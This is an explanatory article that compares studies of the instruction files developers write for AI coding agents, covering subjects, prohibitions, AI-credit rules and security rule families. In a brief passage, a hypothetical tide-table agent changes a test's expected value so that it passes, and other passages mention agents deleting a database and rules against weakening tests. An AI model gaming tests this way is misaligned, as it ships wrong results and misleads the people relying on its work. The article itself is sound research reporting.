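Zarzycki predicted that projects with a larger share of AI-marked commits would have more prohibitions in their instruction files, but found very slightly fewer, about 2% fewer for each standard deviation increase in that share. The share describes a project's recent work in general rather than who wrote the instruction file, so this result is weak evidence about how the files were drafted.

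A count of the instructions in these files measures what agents are told, whoever wrote them. It is less reliable as evidence of what developers worry about, because a generator or an agent may have written the text.

A prohibition is reasonable evidence that somebody was willing to leave it in the file. It may be there because an agent once deleted a database, or because it was in a set of guidelines that looked sensible. The reason is rarely clear from the file, since only 10.8% of repositories include an incident or other evidence for any of their directives. Text from frameworks appears in only 1.6% of sets, so removing it would lower the share of sets with any given kind of rule by at most 1.6 points. Generated drafts could raise or lower these shares by more.

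An omission is even weaker evidence. When a developer accepts a draft generated with a prompt like OpenCode's, a rule about deployment may be missing only because the prompt had no instruction to write one. The file would look the same if the developer had thought deployment was safe or had blocked it in the agent's settings.

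## What subjects do the files cover?

Most instruction files explain how to build and test the project, what its parts do and how its code should look. Fewer of them mention security, speed or the user interface. Three studies that sorted the contents by subject broadly agree on this, although each used its own categories:

| Subject | Files (Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues) | Repositories with Cursor rules (Jiang and Nam) | Repositories (Zarzycki) |
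|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | 68% | 76.7% |
| Coding conventions | 70.8% | 65% | 77.0% |
| The project's purpose and architecture | 68.1% | 71% | 86.2% |
| Commits, reviews and collaboration | 65.1% | 64% | 60.9% |
| Building and running | 63.0% | 72% | 87.6% |
| The agent's own behavior | 24.1% | 50% | 68.5% |

The rows match only roughly. For example, the 68% for testing also covers logging and error handling, and the 87.6% for building includes setting up the environment and delivering the finished software. In all three columns, a single line or sentence is enough for a subject to count. The table therefore shows how many projects mention a subject, but not how much they write about it.

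The studies agree well on the first four rows and fairly well on building. They disagree on the last row, mostly because they define that category differently.

### Sixteen types of content

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues started from the section headings in CLAUDE.md files. Three language models suggested labels for them, and the researchers chose from these or wrote their own, then merged the resulting 61 labels into 16 types. Two people then read 332 files for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot and marked every type they found, about six per file on average. Most of the examples below are quotations from those files:

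| Type | Share of files | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | "Write tests the way a user would use the application" |
| Implementation details | 70.8% | "follow PEP 8; 4-space indentation" |
| Architecture | 68.1% | "Business logic should reside in `src/core`" |
| Development process | 65.1% | "Before pushing: run `just fmt`, `just mypy`, and `just test`" |
| Build and run | 63.0% | "`npm run build` - Production build" |
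| System overview | 59.0% | "Brightroom is a composable image editor library for iOS" |
| Maintenance | 44.6% | "Always attempt to preserve function signatures, argument positions, and names" |
| Configuration and environment | 38.9% | "Install dependencies with development tools" |
| Documentation and references | 26.8% | "Include JSDoc comments for exported functions" |
| Debugging | 25.3% | "Check `error.log` for detailed errors" |
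| AI integration | 24.1% | "You are an expert in React, Next.js, and content management" |
| DevOps (deployment and operation) | 18.4% | A list of the project's automated checks |
| Security | 14.8% | "By default, all services are `protected`" |
| Performance | 14.5% | "Avoid inline object/array creation in render" |
| UI/UX (the user interface) | 8.7% | "Keep users informed without interrupting workflow" |
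| Project management | 5.4% | "reference backlog items to understand context and priorities" |

These percentages come from the revised version of the paper. The first version, from November 2025, had somewhat different figures, which many people still quote.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues consider the low shares for security and performance a significant gap, because an agent without such guidance may write code that works but is slow or vulnerable. They acknowledge that developers may address these concerns elsewhere, such as in code review or automated security scans.

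Security also has a much higher share in the Cursor study, where Jiang and Nam found it in 34% of repositories, and performance in 43%. Part of the difference comes from counting repositories instead of files, since one line in any of a repository's rule files was enough, such as "Cache expensive operations" for performance. The boundaries between categories matter too. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues merged their "Backend & API" label into architecture, but their example heading for that label is "API Key (Development)", which someone else might have filed under security.

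### The same types in a larger collection

Zarzycki compared the corrected census estimates for the 16 types with the earlier study's figures. The earlier figures used in this comparison come only from that study's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, so they differ from those in the table above. For example, the figure for testing is 83%.

Several types were about equally common in both collections. Architecture appeared in 70% of census files and 71% of the earlier ones, implementation details in 69% and 71%, and performance in 15% and 13%. Security was more common in the census, at 28% compared with 17%.

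The largest differences were in AI integration (71% compared with 22%) and documentation and references (72% compared with 29%). Some of this may be a real difference, but models are also poor at recognizing these two types. When Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had GPT-5 label their 332 files, the human readers' final labels matched only 33% of its AI-integration labels and 43% of its documentation labels, compared with 91% for testing. Zarzycki's correction may not fully remove such errors from the census figures.

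The corrected estimate for build and run, 49% (95% interval 27% to 61%), also looks doubtful. Zarzycki, using the Sonnet model and a separate set of categories, found at least one statement about building, the environment or delivery in 87.6% of repositories. That category is broader, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Rules, descriptions and references

A section about testing may explain how the tests work, give a command for running them, or require the agent to write new ones. Zarzycki counted these kinds of statement separately and found that, in the average repository, 52.6% were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and 17.6% were references, such as commands and pointers to other documents.

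The share of references is the least certain of the three. In the hand-coded sample, Zarzycki rarely used the reference label and tended to label lists of commands with comments as rules. A different coder could therefore move much of the 17.6% into the first group.

The balance varies by subject:

| Subject area | Repositories with a rule | Repositories with any statement |
|---|---|---|
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% | 77.0% |
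| Build, environment and delivery | 72.6% | 87.6% |
| Agent workflow and conduct | 67.3% | 68.5% |
| Documentation | 61.7% | 77.3% |
| Testing | 60.2% | 76.7% |
| Version control and collaboration | 58.0% | 60.9% |
| Project knowledge | 54.3% | 86.2% |
| Technical domains | 53.2% | 61.6% |
| Agent tooling | 22.6% | 29.1% |

Almost every repository that mentions the agent's workflow has a rule about it, but about a third of all repositories describe the project without giving any rule on that subject. This makes sense, since a sentence about what a program does rarely needs to be an instruction. The subject areas are the models' choices, which often differed from the human reviewer's, so small differences between rows mean little.

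Projects share broad subjects more than particular requirements. Zarzycki also divided the areas into 57 narrower subjects, and no single one was covered by rules in more than half of the repositories. The most common was checking the work before declaring it done (49.7%), followed by how to write tests (48.2%) and the instruction files themselves (44.3%). On the last subject, a project called Zoonk asks agents to update the file "whenever they learn something new about this project".

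For four subjects related to collaboration, Zarzycki also recorded what the rules require. These figures come from Haiku without correction, and each is a share of the files that have rules on the subject:

- **Pull-request descriptions (1,345 files):** 27.2% require a test plan or other evidence that the change works, 24.2% require the project's template and 15.6% ask for screenshots or similar evidence.
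- **Commit messages (1,739 files):** 36.7% require a structured header, usually in the Conventional Commits format, where a message starts with a word such as `feat:` or `fix:`.
- **Writing tests (2,586 files):** 28.2% require tests to accompany changes, and 14.3% require a test for each bug fix, as the tide-table service does.
- **Code review (401 files):** 7.0% ask the reviewer to check style, while 7.7% tell it not to.

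Projects also differ on whether to disclose the use of AI. Zarzycki found that rules on commit messages prohibit crediting an AI about twice as often as they require it, but rules on pull-request descriptions require disclosure about three times as often as they prohibit it. These are mostly different projects, but one project could consistently prohibit AI credit in commit messages and require disclosure in pull requests, because reviewers decide how closely to check the work when they read the pull request, whereas a commit message stays in the project's history.

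### Advice for any programmer and instructions for a model

Much of this text would be equally useful to a new human colleague. Jiang and Nam made the distinction explicit by giving instructions aimed specifically at language models their own theme, one of five:

| Theme | Repositories | Lines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline: general good practice | 89% | 33% | "Maintain module separation of concerns" |
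| Project: what it does and which tools it uses | 85% | 35% | "Setting up the environment, installing dependencies" |
| Convention: this project's standards | 84% | 15% | "Favor the use of functional components over class components" |
| LLM directive: how the model should respond | 50% | 8% | "Avoid unnecessary verbosity and tangential remarks" |
| Example | 50% | 9% | A link to an earlier pull request |

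Descriptions of the project's architecture, purpose and components make up 26% of all lines, more than any other category within the five themes. Jiang and Nam undercounted examples because they removed code blocks before categorizing the text.

A third of the lines are general guidelines. Some are so general that, in Jiang and Nam's view, any experienced developer already knows them. The advice to separate concerns, for example, probably also appears many times in a model's training data. Jiang and Nam did not test whether repeating such advice helps.

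Directives for the model are less common and take up little space. The most common kind, found in 36% of repositories, concerns behavior, such as "Always ask clarifying questions when you don't have full context". In 30% of repositories, the files list steps for the model to follow, and in 18% they assign it a role, usually expert programmer. Some directives set the language, such as "Respond in Chinese".

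Developers copy a lot of this text. Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of lines were exact duplicates of lines in other repositories. The proportion was higher among directives for the model, which are easy to reuse because they rarely refer to anything in the project. The 28.7% figure is much higher than the census's 3.4% for shared paragraphs, partly because two developers can easily write the same short line independently.

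It isn't always clear whether a rule is meant for programmers or for agents. The rule "Never run `make deploy`" in the tide-table example would probably count as DevOps under the 16 types, because it concerns deployment. Jiang and Nam would probably call it an LLM directive, as they did with a similar rule against running a project's `test-teardown` command. In the census it could belong to either building and delivery or agent workflow. A rule to run the tests before finishing a task could count as testing in one study and agent workflow in another. This helps to explain why the share of projects with instructions on the agent's own behavior ranges from 24.1% to 68.5% in the first table. The data for the lowest figure are also a year older, so a real increase may account for some of the difference.

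### Values in the files

Some instructions are ethical as well as practical. They may concern accessibility, privacy or honesty about the use of AI. Zarzycki cites a study of such guidance, *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* by Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), as one of the existing taxonomies of agent rules.

The general classifications have no category for values, so values appear under other subjects. Jiang and Nam count accessibility as part of the user interface, together with usability and translation. Their example requires every button, link and form control to be usable with a keyboard. The 34% of Cursor repositories with user-interface guidance is therefore an upper limit on the share that mention accessibility under that heading, and the real share could be much lower. Jiang and Nam put privacy under security, and the census lists rules on disclosing AI use among the requirements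 for commits and pull requests.

### What developers value and what fills the files

Cai and colleagues compared what developers say is important with what projects write down. They sorted the rules in their sample into five main categories with 25 subcategories. One main category, architecture and design, covers the choice of technologies, the structure of the system and broad design principles, such as "Apply SOLID principles, Clean Architecture, and Domain-Driven Design (DDD)". Another, code implementation, covers more concrete rules, such as how to name constants or handle errors. The classification also includes rules on testing strategy, the development environment and the AI's own behavior.

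The surveyed practitioners rated the importance of all 25 subcategories from 1 to 5. They rated architectural constraints highly, but the rules in the repositories were mainly about workflow and code formatting.

This could mean that developers neglect what matters most to them, or that they write each rule only once and some subjects have more details to cover. A project can state its main architectural decision in one sentence, while naming conventions may take twenty. A single line that keeps business logic out of the user interface could affect more of the code than all the naming rules together.

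The survey respondents also differ from the developers behind the repositories. Cai and colleagues found that 49.4% of the projects had a single contributor and 60.2% had fewer than 50 commits. Among the 99 respondents, 39 described themselves as software architects and 40 as technical leads or engineering managers, with some choosing both. People in those jobs may care more about architecture than someone building a small web application alone. The rating scale was also ambiguous, because its lowest point meant "completely unimportant/rarely used". Respondents who considered a subject important but seldom wrote rules about it had no obvious answer.

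Architecture appears in 68.1% of the instruction files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read, and it accounts for many of the project descriptions in Cursor rules. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies may come from how researchers divide the text. Jiang and Nam count a long list of directories as many lines, while Cai and colleagues could count it as a single rule.

### Differences between tools

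The subjects vary little between agents. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found all 16 types in the files for each of the three tools, and a type's share of the labels usually differed by only one to three percentage points between tools. Testing was slightly more common in Codex files, and debugging was slightly more common in Copilot files.

The clearest difference was that Claude Code files had more instructions on building and running the project. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues suggest that developers often use Claude Code where they expect the agent to run the build itself. Another possible reason is that many developers kept the build commands from an `/init` draft, in which case the files would differ even if people used the tools the same way.

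In the census, CLAUDE.md also had a larger share of descriptions than a separate AGENTS.md in the same repository, by 4.2 to 8.4 percentage points (95% interval). Since both files come from the same project, its language, age or popularity can't explain the difference. Zarzycki chose this test after seeing a similar pattern in the overall data, so it is not an independent confirmation. The test also covers only the minority of projects that maintain two separate texts, and it does not show whether the files differ in subject.

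### Differences between languages and projects

Some programming languages need a separate step, called compilation, that turns the code into a form the computer can run. As Zarzycki predicted, projects in compiled languages more often explained how to build and run the software. Their odds of doing so were 1.68 times as high as for projects in other languages. For example, if 60% of the other projects had such instructions, about 72% of the compiled ones would.

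Jiang and Nam found that JavaScript repositories had on average 92 lines of guidelines and 102 lines about the project, compared with 50 and 59 in TypeScript. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what kind of data each variable holds. Jiang and Nam suggest that these declarations let the model infer more from the code, so developers need to explain less. That is plausible, but the JavaScript average comes from only 17 repositories, and the amount of text varies enormously between projects, so one or two very long sets of rules could produce much of the difference. The PHP average, the highest of any language at 207 lines, calls for the same caution because it comes from only ten repositories.

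Their results for project types have similar limits. They identified the types by grouping topic labels that project owners had chosen, and the types overlap with languages, since most websites use JavaScript or TypeScript. Data-analysis projects averaged 43 lines of examples, compared with 13 for web development. Plugins and extensions for coding assistants had 69 lines of project information, compared with 39 for web development. Jiang and Nam think developers explain more where a model will have seen little public documentation.

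In the census, Zarzycki tested whether 13 features of the instruction sets, such as their length and the subjects they cover, were related to several characteristics of the projects. The number of commits in the past year was related to 11 of the features, while language and project type were each related to six. More active projects were more likely to cover version control, documentation and the agent's workflow, and less likely to cover project knowledge.

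Popular projects were also more likely to have rules on pull requests or AI contributions. They probably receive more work from strangers, which would give them a reason to write such rules. But the data cover only one moment, so they can't show whether a project changed its instructions as it became more popular.

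## How often do the files forbid something?

In the census, 77.8% of instruction sets contain a prohibition, but prohibitions make up only 15.8% of the directives in an average repository. Both figures come from the sample that Zarzycki labeled using the Sonnet model.

Suppose the tide-table service's AGENTS.md grows to 19 directives. Three of them forbid something: running `make deploy`, editing the finished tables by hand, and deleting a failing test. The other 16 tell the agent what to do or what it may do. The file counts towards the 77.8% because it contains at least one prohibition. Prohibitions make up 3 of its 19 directives, or 15.8%.

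On average, 15.8% of the directives in a set are prohibitions, but that includes the 22.2% of sets that have none. Among the 77.8% that forbid something, the average is 20.3% (15.8% ÷ 77.8%), or about one directive in five. Ten repositories with 20 directives each would roughly match the census figures if eight had four prohibitions each and two had none.

Prohibitions also seem to cluster in some projects. If every directive had a 15.8% chance of being a prohibition, 96% of files with 19 directives would contain at least one, and the share would drop to 77.8% only for files with about nine. The average file in the census has 52 statements, roughly half of them rules. A few very long files raise that average, but some developers probably also write a lot of guidance without forbidding anything.

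### Form and subject

The 77.8% figure for prohibitions is slightly higher than the 72.6% of repositories with a rule on building, the environment or delivery. A prohibition is a way of phrasing a rule on any subject, so the two figures don't compare the popularity of two subjects. "Never run `make deploy`" counts towards both figures. The advice to "avoid classes", in a community rule file that Cai and colleagues reproduce, is a prohibition about code style.

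The sample file from the tide-table project has no permissions and no rules marked as mandatory, so the last two lines of this table are additions:

| Line | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| This service publishes tide tables for small harbours. | Description | Project knowledge |
| Build: `make build` | Reference | Building |
| Use single quotes in Python code. | Plain imperative | Code style |
| Add a test for every bug you fix. | Plain imperative | Testing |
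| Never run `make deploy`. | Prohibition | Delivery |
| You must run `make check` before you commit. | Mandatory rule | Checking the work |
| You may skip the tests if you only change documentation. | Permission | Testing |

Plain imperatives, which have no "must" or "always", are the most common form in the census. Deleting "You must" from the sixth line would make it a plain imperative without changing what the agent has to do.

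In 80.9% of sets, at least one rule is marked as mandatory. These sets overlap with the 77.8% because Zarzycki recorded how binding a directive is separately from its *polarity* (whether it tells the agent to do something or not to do it). A line that starts with "never" can count as both a prohibition and a mandatory rule.

Mohsenimofidi and colleagues had earlier read 50 sections on conventions in AGENTS.md files and described five styles of writing:

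- **Descriptive:** "This project uses the Linux Kernel Style Guideline."
- **Prescriptive:** "Follow the existing code style and conventions."
- **Prohibitive:** "Never commit directly to the main branch."
- **Explanatory:** "Avoid hard-coded waits to prevent timing issues in CI environments."
- **Conditional:** "If you need to use reflection, use ReflectionUtils APIs."

They say prohibitions are common but give no count. To count them, they would have had to decide how to handle statements that fit more than one category, since their example of an explanatory statement is also a prohibition.

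### Reasons, exceptions and emphasis

Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives come without a reason, although 82.9% of sets give one somewhere. Only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or similar evidence for any directive. Developers told Cai and colleagues that they typically respond to an AI's mistake by adding a prohibition, so presumably many incidents led to a rule but were never recorded in the file.

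The prohibition in the sample file could take three forms:

- Never run `make deploy`.
- Never run `make deploy`, because it sends the tables to every harbour at once.
- Never run `make deploy`. In March it sent half-finished tables to every harbour.

The second version helps a reader with cases that the rule doesn't name. For example, if the project later adds a `make publish` command that does the same thing, the reason covers that too. The third version also helps future maintainers judge whether the rule is still necessary, for instance after somebody has fixed the deployment script. Zarzycki leaves open whether reasons or emphasis change what agents do.

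Directives include exceptions more often than evidence. In 53.7% of repositories, at least one directive includes an exception, and in 54.7%, at least one applies at a specific point in the work, such as before a commit. Jiang and Nam quote a Cursor rule file in which a developer bans the agent from running `test-teardown` but adds, "I will do that manually or request it explicitly". The agent may therefore run the command when asked.

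All of these figures cover directives in general. Prohibitions might come with reasons or exceptions more often than other directives do, or less often.

Vague directives, such as an instruction to write good code, appear in 40.5% of repositories but make up only 3.5% of directives. Based on the models' classifications, most directives are therefore specific enough to act on.

Developers also use capital letters to make rules stand out, as in "DO NOT TOUCH THIS FILE". Zarzycki found that projects with more emphasis in their files were slightly less likely to have rules about the typical failures of coding agents. For each standard deviation more emphasis, the odds of having such rules were 7% lower (95% interval 1% to 12%). This is the opposite of what Zarzycki predicted, and it doesn't support the idea that projects with more capitals have paid more attention to how agents fail.

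### What the rules forbid

Many prohibitions concern security-relevant actions, such as deleting data, but developers also forbid plenty of things that are merely annoying or bad practice. This table shows some of what the rules on the four collaboration subjects forbid, again going by Haiku's uncorrected labels:

| Subject | Files with rules on it | What some of the rules forbid | Share of those files |
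|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 2,586 | Trivial tests | 8.1% |
| | | Some uses of mocks (stand-ins for real components) | 5.4% |
| | | Skipping, weakening or deleting tests | 4.9% |
| Commit messages | 1,739 | Crediting an AI | 7.4% |
| Pull-request descriptions | 1,345 | Excessive length and irrelevant detail | 4.8% |
| | | Test plans or other evidence of testing | 4.4% |
| Code review | 401 | Comments on style | 7.7% |

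A trivial test is one that could hardly fail, such as a check that a constant has the value the programmer just gave it. Such tests make the test suite longer without making the program safer.

Weakening a test is a more serious problem. Suppose a test in the tide-table project expects high water at 14:05, but the program calculates 14:50. An agent told to make the tests pass can either fix the calculation or change the expected time to 14:50. Both make the test pass, but changing the expected time leaves the harbour with a wrong table.

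The entry on evidence of testing is odd because six times as many files require such evidence as forbid it. Zarzycki's category is too broad to show exactly what the 4.4% forbid. It may be a separate test-plan section, or claims about tests that nobody ran.

These percentages represent few files. The 8.1% for trivial tests is about 210 files, or 3% of all files in the census, and the 7.7% for comments on style is about 31. Nearly four in five sets forbid something, but on these four subjects they forbid different things. A prohibition on another subject could be much more common, since these four are a small part of what the files cover.

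Developers can also phrase a prohibition as a requirement. In the category for skipping, weakening or deleting tests, Haiku labelled 4.9% of files as prohibiting and another 3.1% as requiring. The second group probably contains rules such as "Keep existing tests intact". If so, counting only prohibitions leaves out many of the files meant to prevent this behavior.

### Crediting an AI

Among repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibit crediting an AI (95% interval 6.3% to 8.9%), while only 59 repositories require it. The first of these figures is a percentage and the second is a count. Counting files makes them comparable:

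| Where the credit would appear | Files that require it | Files that prohibit it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message | 3.5% (about 61) | 7.4% (about 129) |
| Pull-request description | 5.7% (about 77) | 1.9% (about 26) |

Most projects write nothing about the matter. In total, Zarzycki counted 141 repositories whose files prohibit AI attribution, a little over 2% of adopters.

If a project has no such rule, the agent's default applies. When the default is to add the credit, developers who want it don't need to write anything, but those who object have to write a prohibition or change the agent's settings. The two-to-one ratio in commit messages therefore probably exaggerates how many developers object.

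Policies for human contributors clearly favour disclosure. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,000 of the most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found 118 with rules on the use of AI, mostly in their contribution guidelines. Sixty of these policies (51%) require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Four say disclosure is unnecessary, including the policy of the database project ClickHouse, which compares AI to "an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard". The results include no category for policies that forbid disclosure. Another 26 policies discourage contributors from using AI at all.

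The 51% is a generous count. Hora and Robbes list Electron's policy among those that require disclosure, although it only encourages disclosure. Other policies require it only when the use of AI was "significant" or "meaningful", so contributors have to decide for themselves what that means.

The two kinds of document may differ because they have different readers. A contribution policy is for people whose work the maintainers haven't reviewed yet, and who may have used AI without understanding the result. An instruction file also applies to the maintainers' own agents, and maintainers don't need a note in the commit message to know they used an agent.

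Some projects may also object to calling a model an author but still want to know that it was used. Electron suggests the label `Assisted-By:` in commit messages, which names the tool without making it a co-author. A file that told agents to use this label instead of `Co-Authored-By:` would forbid one label and require the other, so the 7.4% may include projects that favor disclosure.

### Counts from other studies

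*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the study most concerned with positive versus negative rules, but it doesn't report how common prohibitions are. The researchers collected 25,532 rules from 679 files and ran experiments on whether the two kinds affect an agent differently. The closest figure is the 3.0% of collected rules in the safety category, one of six, which they describe as negative constraints such as "do not modify unrelated files".

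That 3.0% is not comparable with the census's 15.8%. Each rule could be in only one category, so a prohibition about formatting would normally count as code style. The largest category, at 64.9%, covers project-specific text, including plain information such as where to find an API key. Zarzycki would class that as a description and leave it out of the directives.

Zhang and colleagues began with 42,199 rules and removed duplicates and everything shorter than 30 characters. "Never run `make deploy`." has 24 characters, so this filter would delete the only prohibition in the sample file and keep the two plain imperatives, which have 33 characters each. Short prohibitions are probably common. Of the 679 files, 193 came from a public collection of Cursor rules, and a language model converted them to a common format, which could have changed some of the wording.

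They report that five of the 18 rules they wrote for some of the experiments are negative and thirteen are positive. This split reflects the design of the experiment, so it isn't evidence of what developers write.

The studies of Cursor rules don't estimate how common prohibitions are. Jiang and Nam classified lines by subject, as Cai and colleagues did with rules, and their category for guidelines combines practices to follow with pitfalls to avoid. Jiang and Nam mention that developers sometimes include specific prohibitions for the model, and quote a few, including one against creating directories that don't fit the project's pattern. The census is the only one of these studies with an estimate, and no independent count is available to check it against.

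### Why searching for "never" gives the wrong number

Searching the files for "never" and "do not" would take much less computation than having a model read every statement. Zarzycki counted such words after removing code blocks, but describes the results as counts of wording rather than meaning. Zarzycki also had to correct or drop three of the search patterns after checking their matches in context.

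The 18 rules from Zhang and colleagues show what goes wrong. A search for "do not", "don't" and "never" finds seven of them. Five are the ones that the researchers labelled as negative. The other two are:

- An instruction to run the tests to verify that "your changes don't break anything". This is a positive instruction that happens to contain the word.
- "Ensure your changes are complete; do not leave TODOs or partial implementations." The first half is positive and the second half is a prohibition. The researchers counted the whole rule as positive.

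The search also misses a rule that tells the agent to fix the cause of a failing test "rather than modifying tests". A person counting every rule that excludes something would include this one and the rule about TODOs, but not the one about running the tests. The total would still be seven, but for a different set of rules. There is no reason to expect the misses and false alarms to cancel out in a larger collection.

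Prohibitions that a keyword search misses are easy to find in other files. Cai and colleagues quote the rule "Always use 'docker compose' command instead of docker-compose", which rules out the older command without any of the usual prohibition words. The rule "avoid classes" doesn't contain them either. Adding "avoid" and "instead of" to the search would catch both rules, but also sentences that forbid nothing, such as "This cache avoids repeated downloads". A search for English words also misses prohibitions written in Chinese.

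A count of prohibitions can also wrongly include descriptions. For example, "The server never writes to disk" describes the program and doesn't instruct the agent.

Even a careful reader has to decide how to count lines that mix an instruction with a prohibition. The full line about classes, "Use functional and declarative programming patterns; avoid classes," could count as one positive rule, one prohibition or one of each. The choice affects the 15.8% more than the 77.8%, because a file with one clear prohibition counts towards the 77.8% however its mixed lines are counted. For this reason, Zarzycki had the model label each part of a rule separately for the four collaboration subjects.

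Reading for meaning can also miss rules at the first step, when they are extracted. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) extracted security rules from 481 CLAUDE.md files, then reviewed complete files by hand and found that the extraction had captured only 66.3% of the eligible rules. Yan was searching for one kind of rule, while Zarzycki's model divided whole files into statements, so the two methods may miss very different shares. But Zarzycki's reviewer judged only statements the model had already extracted, so that review didn't measure how many the model missed.

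If the census missed prohibitions at the rate Yan found, a file with one prohibition would appear to have none about a third of the time, and a file with three would appear to have none about 4% of the time. The true share of sets that forbid something would then be higher than 77.8%, mostly because of files with only one or two prohibitions. The 15.8% would change little if the model missed other directives just as often.

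## Which risky actions do the files mention, and which do they leave out?

Most of the security rules that researchers have counted are about access and approval, destructive commands or secrets. Nobody has published a count of rules against force-pushing, deploying or spending money, so it's unclear how often developers leave those actions out.

The best evidence comes from Yan, who studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026. Yan found and sorted the security rules in these files, mainly to check whether Claude Code has a built-in control that matches each one (usually it doesn't).

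In this study, a *security rule* is an instruction whose violation could expose or alter data, interrupt a system, bypass a permission or approval, or harm privacy. The tide-table project's rule "Never run `make deploy`" would probably qualify, because an accidental deployment changes what the harbours see, but its rule about single quotes would not.

### How Yan found the rules

Yan searched GitHub for files named CLAUDE.md and examined 647 repositories. These are not a random sample, because the search returns at most 1,000 results, sorted by relevance. Yan dropped forks, files under 500 characters and files mostly in other languages, which left one file from each of 481 repositories. Most were recent, obscure projects, and more than half had no stars, while every project in the census had at least 1,000 stars.

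The extraction had three steps:

1. A parser split each file into lines, and long paragraphs into sentences, ignoring code blocks.
2. It kept the segments that contained a rule word such as "must", "never", "only", "do not" or "ask before". This left 4,661 segments.
3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether ignoring each segment could cause a security or privacy harm. It marked 870 segments as security rules and assigned each to a family.

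The second step depends on wording. If the tide-table file had the line "Deployment is for maintainers", a person would read it as a rule, but the parser would discard it.

The first rule word was "only" in 294 of the 870 rules, "never" in 291, "do not" in 101 and "must not" in 8. A rule with "only" allows an action in some circumstances and forbids it in the rest.

Two security practitioners then labelled 180 of the segments without seeing the model's labels. Their agreed labels, weighted to represent all the segments, suggest that 89% of the segments the model marked as security rules were security rules, but that it marked only 67% of the security rules in the segments it processed. Correcting for both errors gives an estimate of about 1,160 security rules in the 4,661 segments (870 × 0.894 / 0.672), instead of 870. Given the uncertainty in the 67% alone, the total could be anywhere from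 900 to 1,500.

### Six families of rule

| Family | Rules | Share of the 870 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization and approval | 290 | 33% | "one service module must never use another's database layer" |
| Destructive commands | 248 | 29% | "commit and push only when asked" |
| Secrets and credentials | 140 | 16% | "do not run rails credentials" |
| Personal data | 54 | 6% | "never log passwords, tokens, IBAN, or customer location" |
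| Network access | 34 | 4% | "programs must execute fully offline once validated" |
| Other | 104 | 12% | "do not use eval() or assign directly to document.cookie" |

The examples are Yan's, with identifying details removed. The `rails credentials` command gives access to the stored passwords of a program built with Rails, a web framework. In JavaScript, `eval()` runs text as code, which is dangerous if the text came from a stranger.

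The family names can mislead. The example from the largest family is about the program's design (which module may use which database layer), although the family's name might suggest rules about when an agent needs permission. The rule on `eval()` is also about code that the agent writes, whereas "commit and push only when asked" limits what the agent does on its own initiative. Both kinds of rule matter for security, but Yan doesn't report how many of the 870 rules are of each kind. The number that limit the agent's own actions could be much smaller.

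"Commit and push only when asked" also fits poorly in the destructive family, since an ordinary push adds commits without destroying anything. A human might well have put it under approval. One practitioner sorted 91 of the security rules into the same six families and agreed with the model on 69.2% of them. Weighted agreement was 57.1%, with a 95% interval of 43% to 73%.

The model's labels matched the practitioner's for all 14 rules the practitioner put under secrets and all four under network access. Most of the disagreement was over authorization, where the labels matched for only 20 of the practitioner's 37 rules and the model put ten of the others under destructive actions. The order of the two largest families is therefore uncertain, and Yan treats the whole breakdown as exploratory. It seems safer to say that rules about secrets are fairly common and rules about network access are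 rare.

Developers don't seem to copy these rules much. Only 17 of the 870 rules repeat another in the collection, even ignoring small differences such as names and numbers. In the Cursor files that Jiang and Nam studied, more than a quarter of all lines were exact copies. Security rules may be more specific to a project than general advice on clean code.

### Files without a security rule

The 870 rules come from 201 repositories. In the other 280 files, 58% of the total, Yan's method found no security rule at all.

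Some of the files that appear to have no security rule do contain one. The word search missed about a third of the eligible rules, and the model then missed about a third of those it was shown. If these errors are independent, each rule had about a 45% chance of being counted (0.663 × 0.672). A file with one security rule would then appear to have none 55% of the time. The chance falls to 31% for a file with two rules and 5% for a file with five.

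False positives make the 58% too low, because a file whose only marked segment isn't really a security rule should have been counted as having none. This effect is probably small. The 201 repositories have a median of two rules, so at most 100 of them have only one marked segment. If 11% of those segments are false positives, about 11 files are in the wrong group, which changes the share by about two percentage points. Missed rules probably have a larger effect, so the true share of files without security rules is likely below 58%.

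To measure what the search missed, one practitioner read 50 files in full and found 95 security rules, about two per file. The search had missed 32 of them, including statements without a rule word and rules split between a heading and the text below it. Yan doesn't report how many of the 50 files had no security rule, which would be the most direct check on the 58%.

A few projects write far more rules than the rest, so the average of two per file doesn't describe a typical file. One repository had 78 of the 870 rules, and the top five had 208, almost a quarter. A sample of 50 files could easily contain none of those five. This may be why the search found only 1.3 of the practitioner's rules per file in the sample, while the model marked 1.8 per file in the whole collection. The practitioner may also have been stricter than the model. Of the 135 passages first written down, the practitioner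 discarded 40 because they only described the system.

Yan also ran the same procedure on CLAUDE.md files from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' collection. It marked 773 security rules in 701 files, or 1.1 per file. Those files are about a year older, so developers may have started writing more security rules since then, but the collections also differ in other ways. For example, the older one includes only projects with at least five stars.

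In Yan's sample, 42% of files contain something the model classified as a security rule. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found security content in only 14.8% of theirs, but they counted files that discuss security considerations, vulnerabilities or best practices for the system. Their example explains which users can reach which services and places no limits on the agent. They would probably have classified a rule like "commit and push only when asked" under development process. The presence or absence of a security section therefore doesn't establish whether a file restricts dangerous actions.

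### Security in Cursor rules

*A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 4.4% of the instructions the researchers categorized concern security. That figure comes from 65 files they read by hand, 14 of which were in Cursor's newer `.mdc` format. Yan cites it as a finding about the study's full collection of 12,110 `.cursorrules` files from 11,427 repositories, but the researchers warn that the sample, though random, is too small to represent that collection.

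The 4.4% is the sum of security practices, at 2.5% of the coded passages, and access control, at 1.9%. A table in the paper puts access control at 1.0%, which would lower the total to 3.5%, but the difference hardly matters with so few files.

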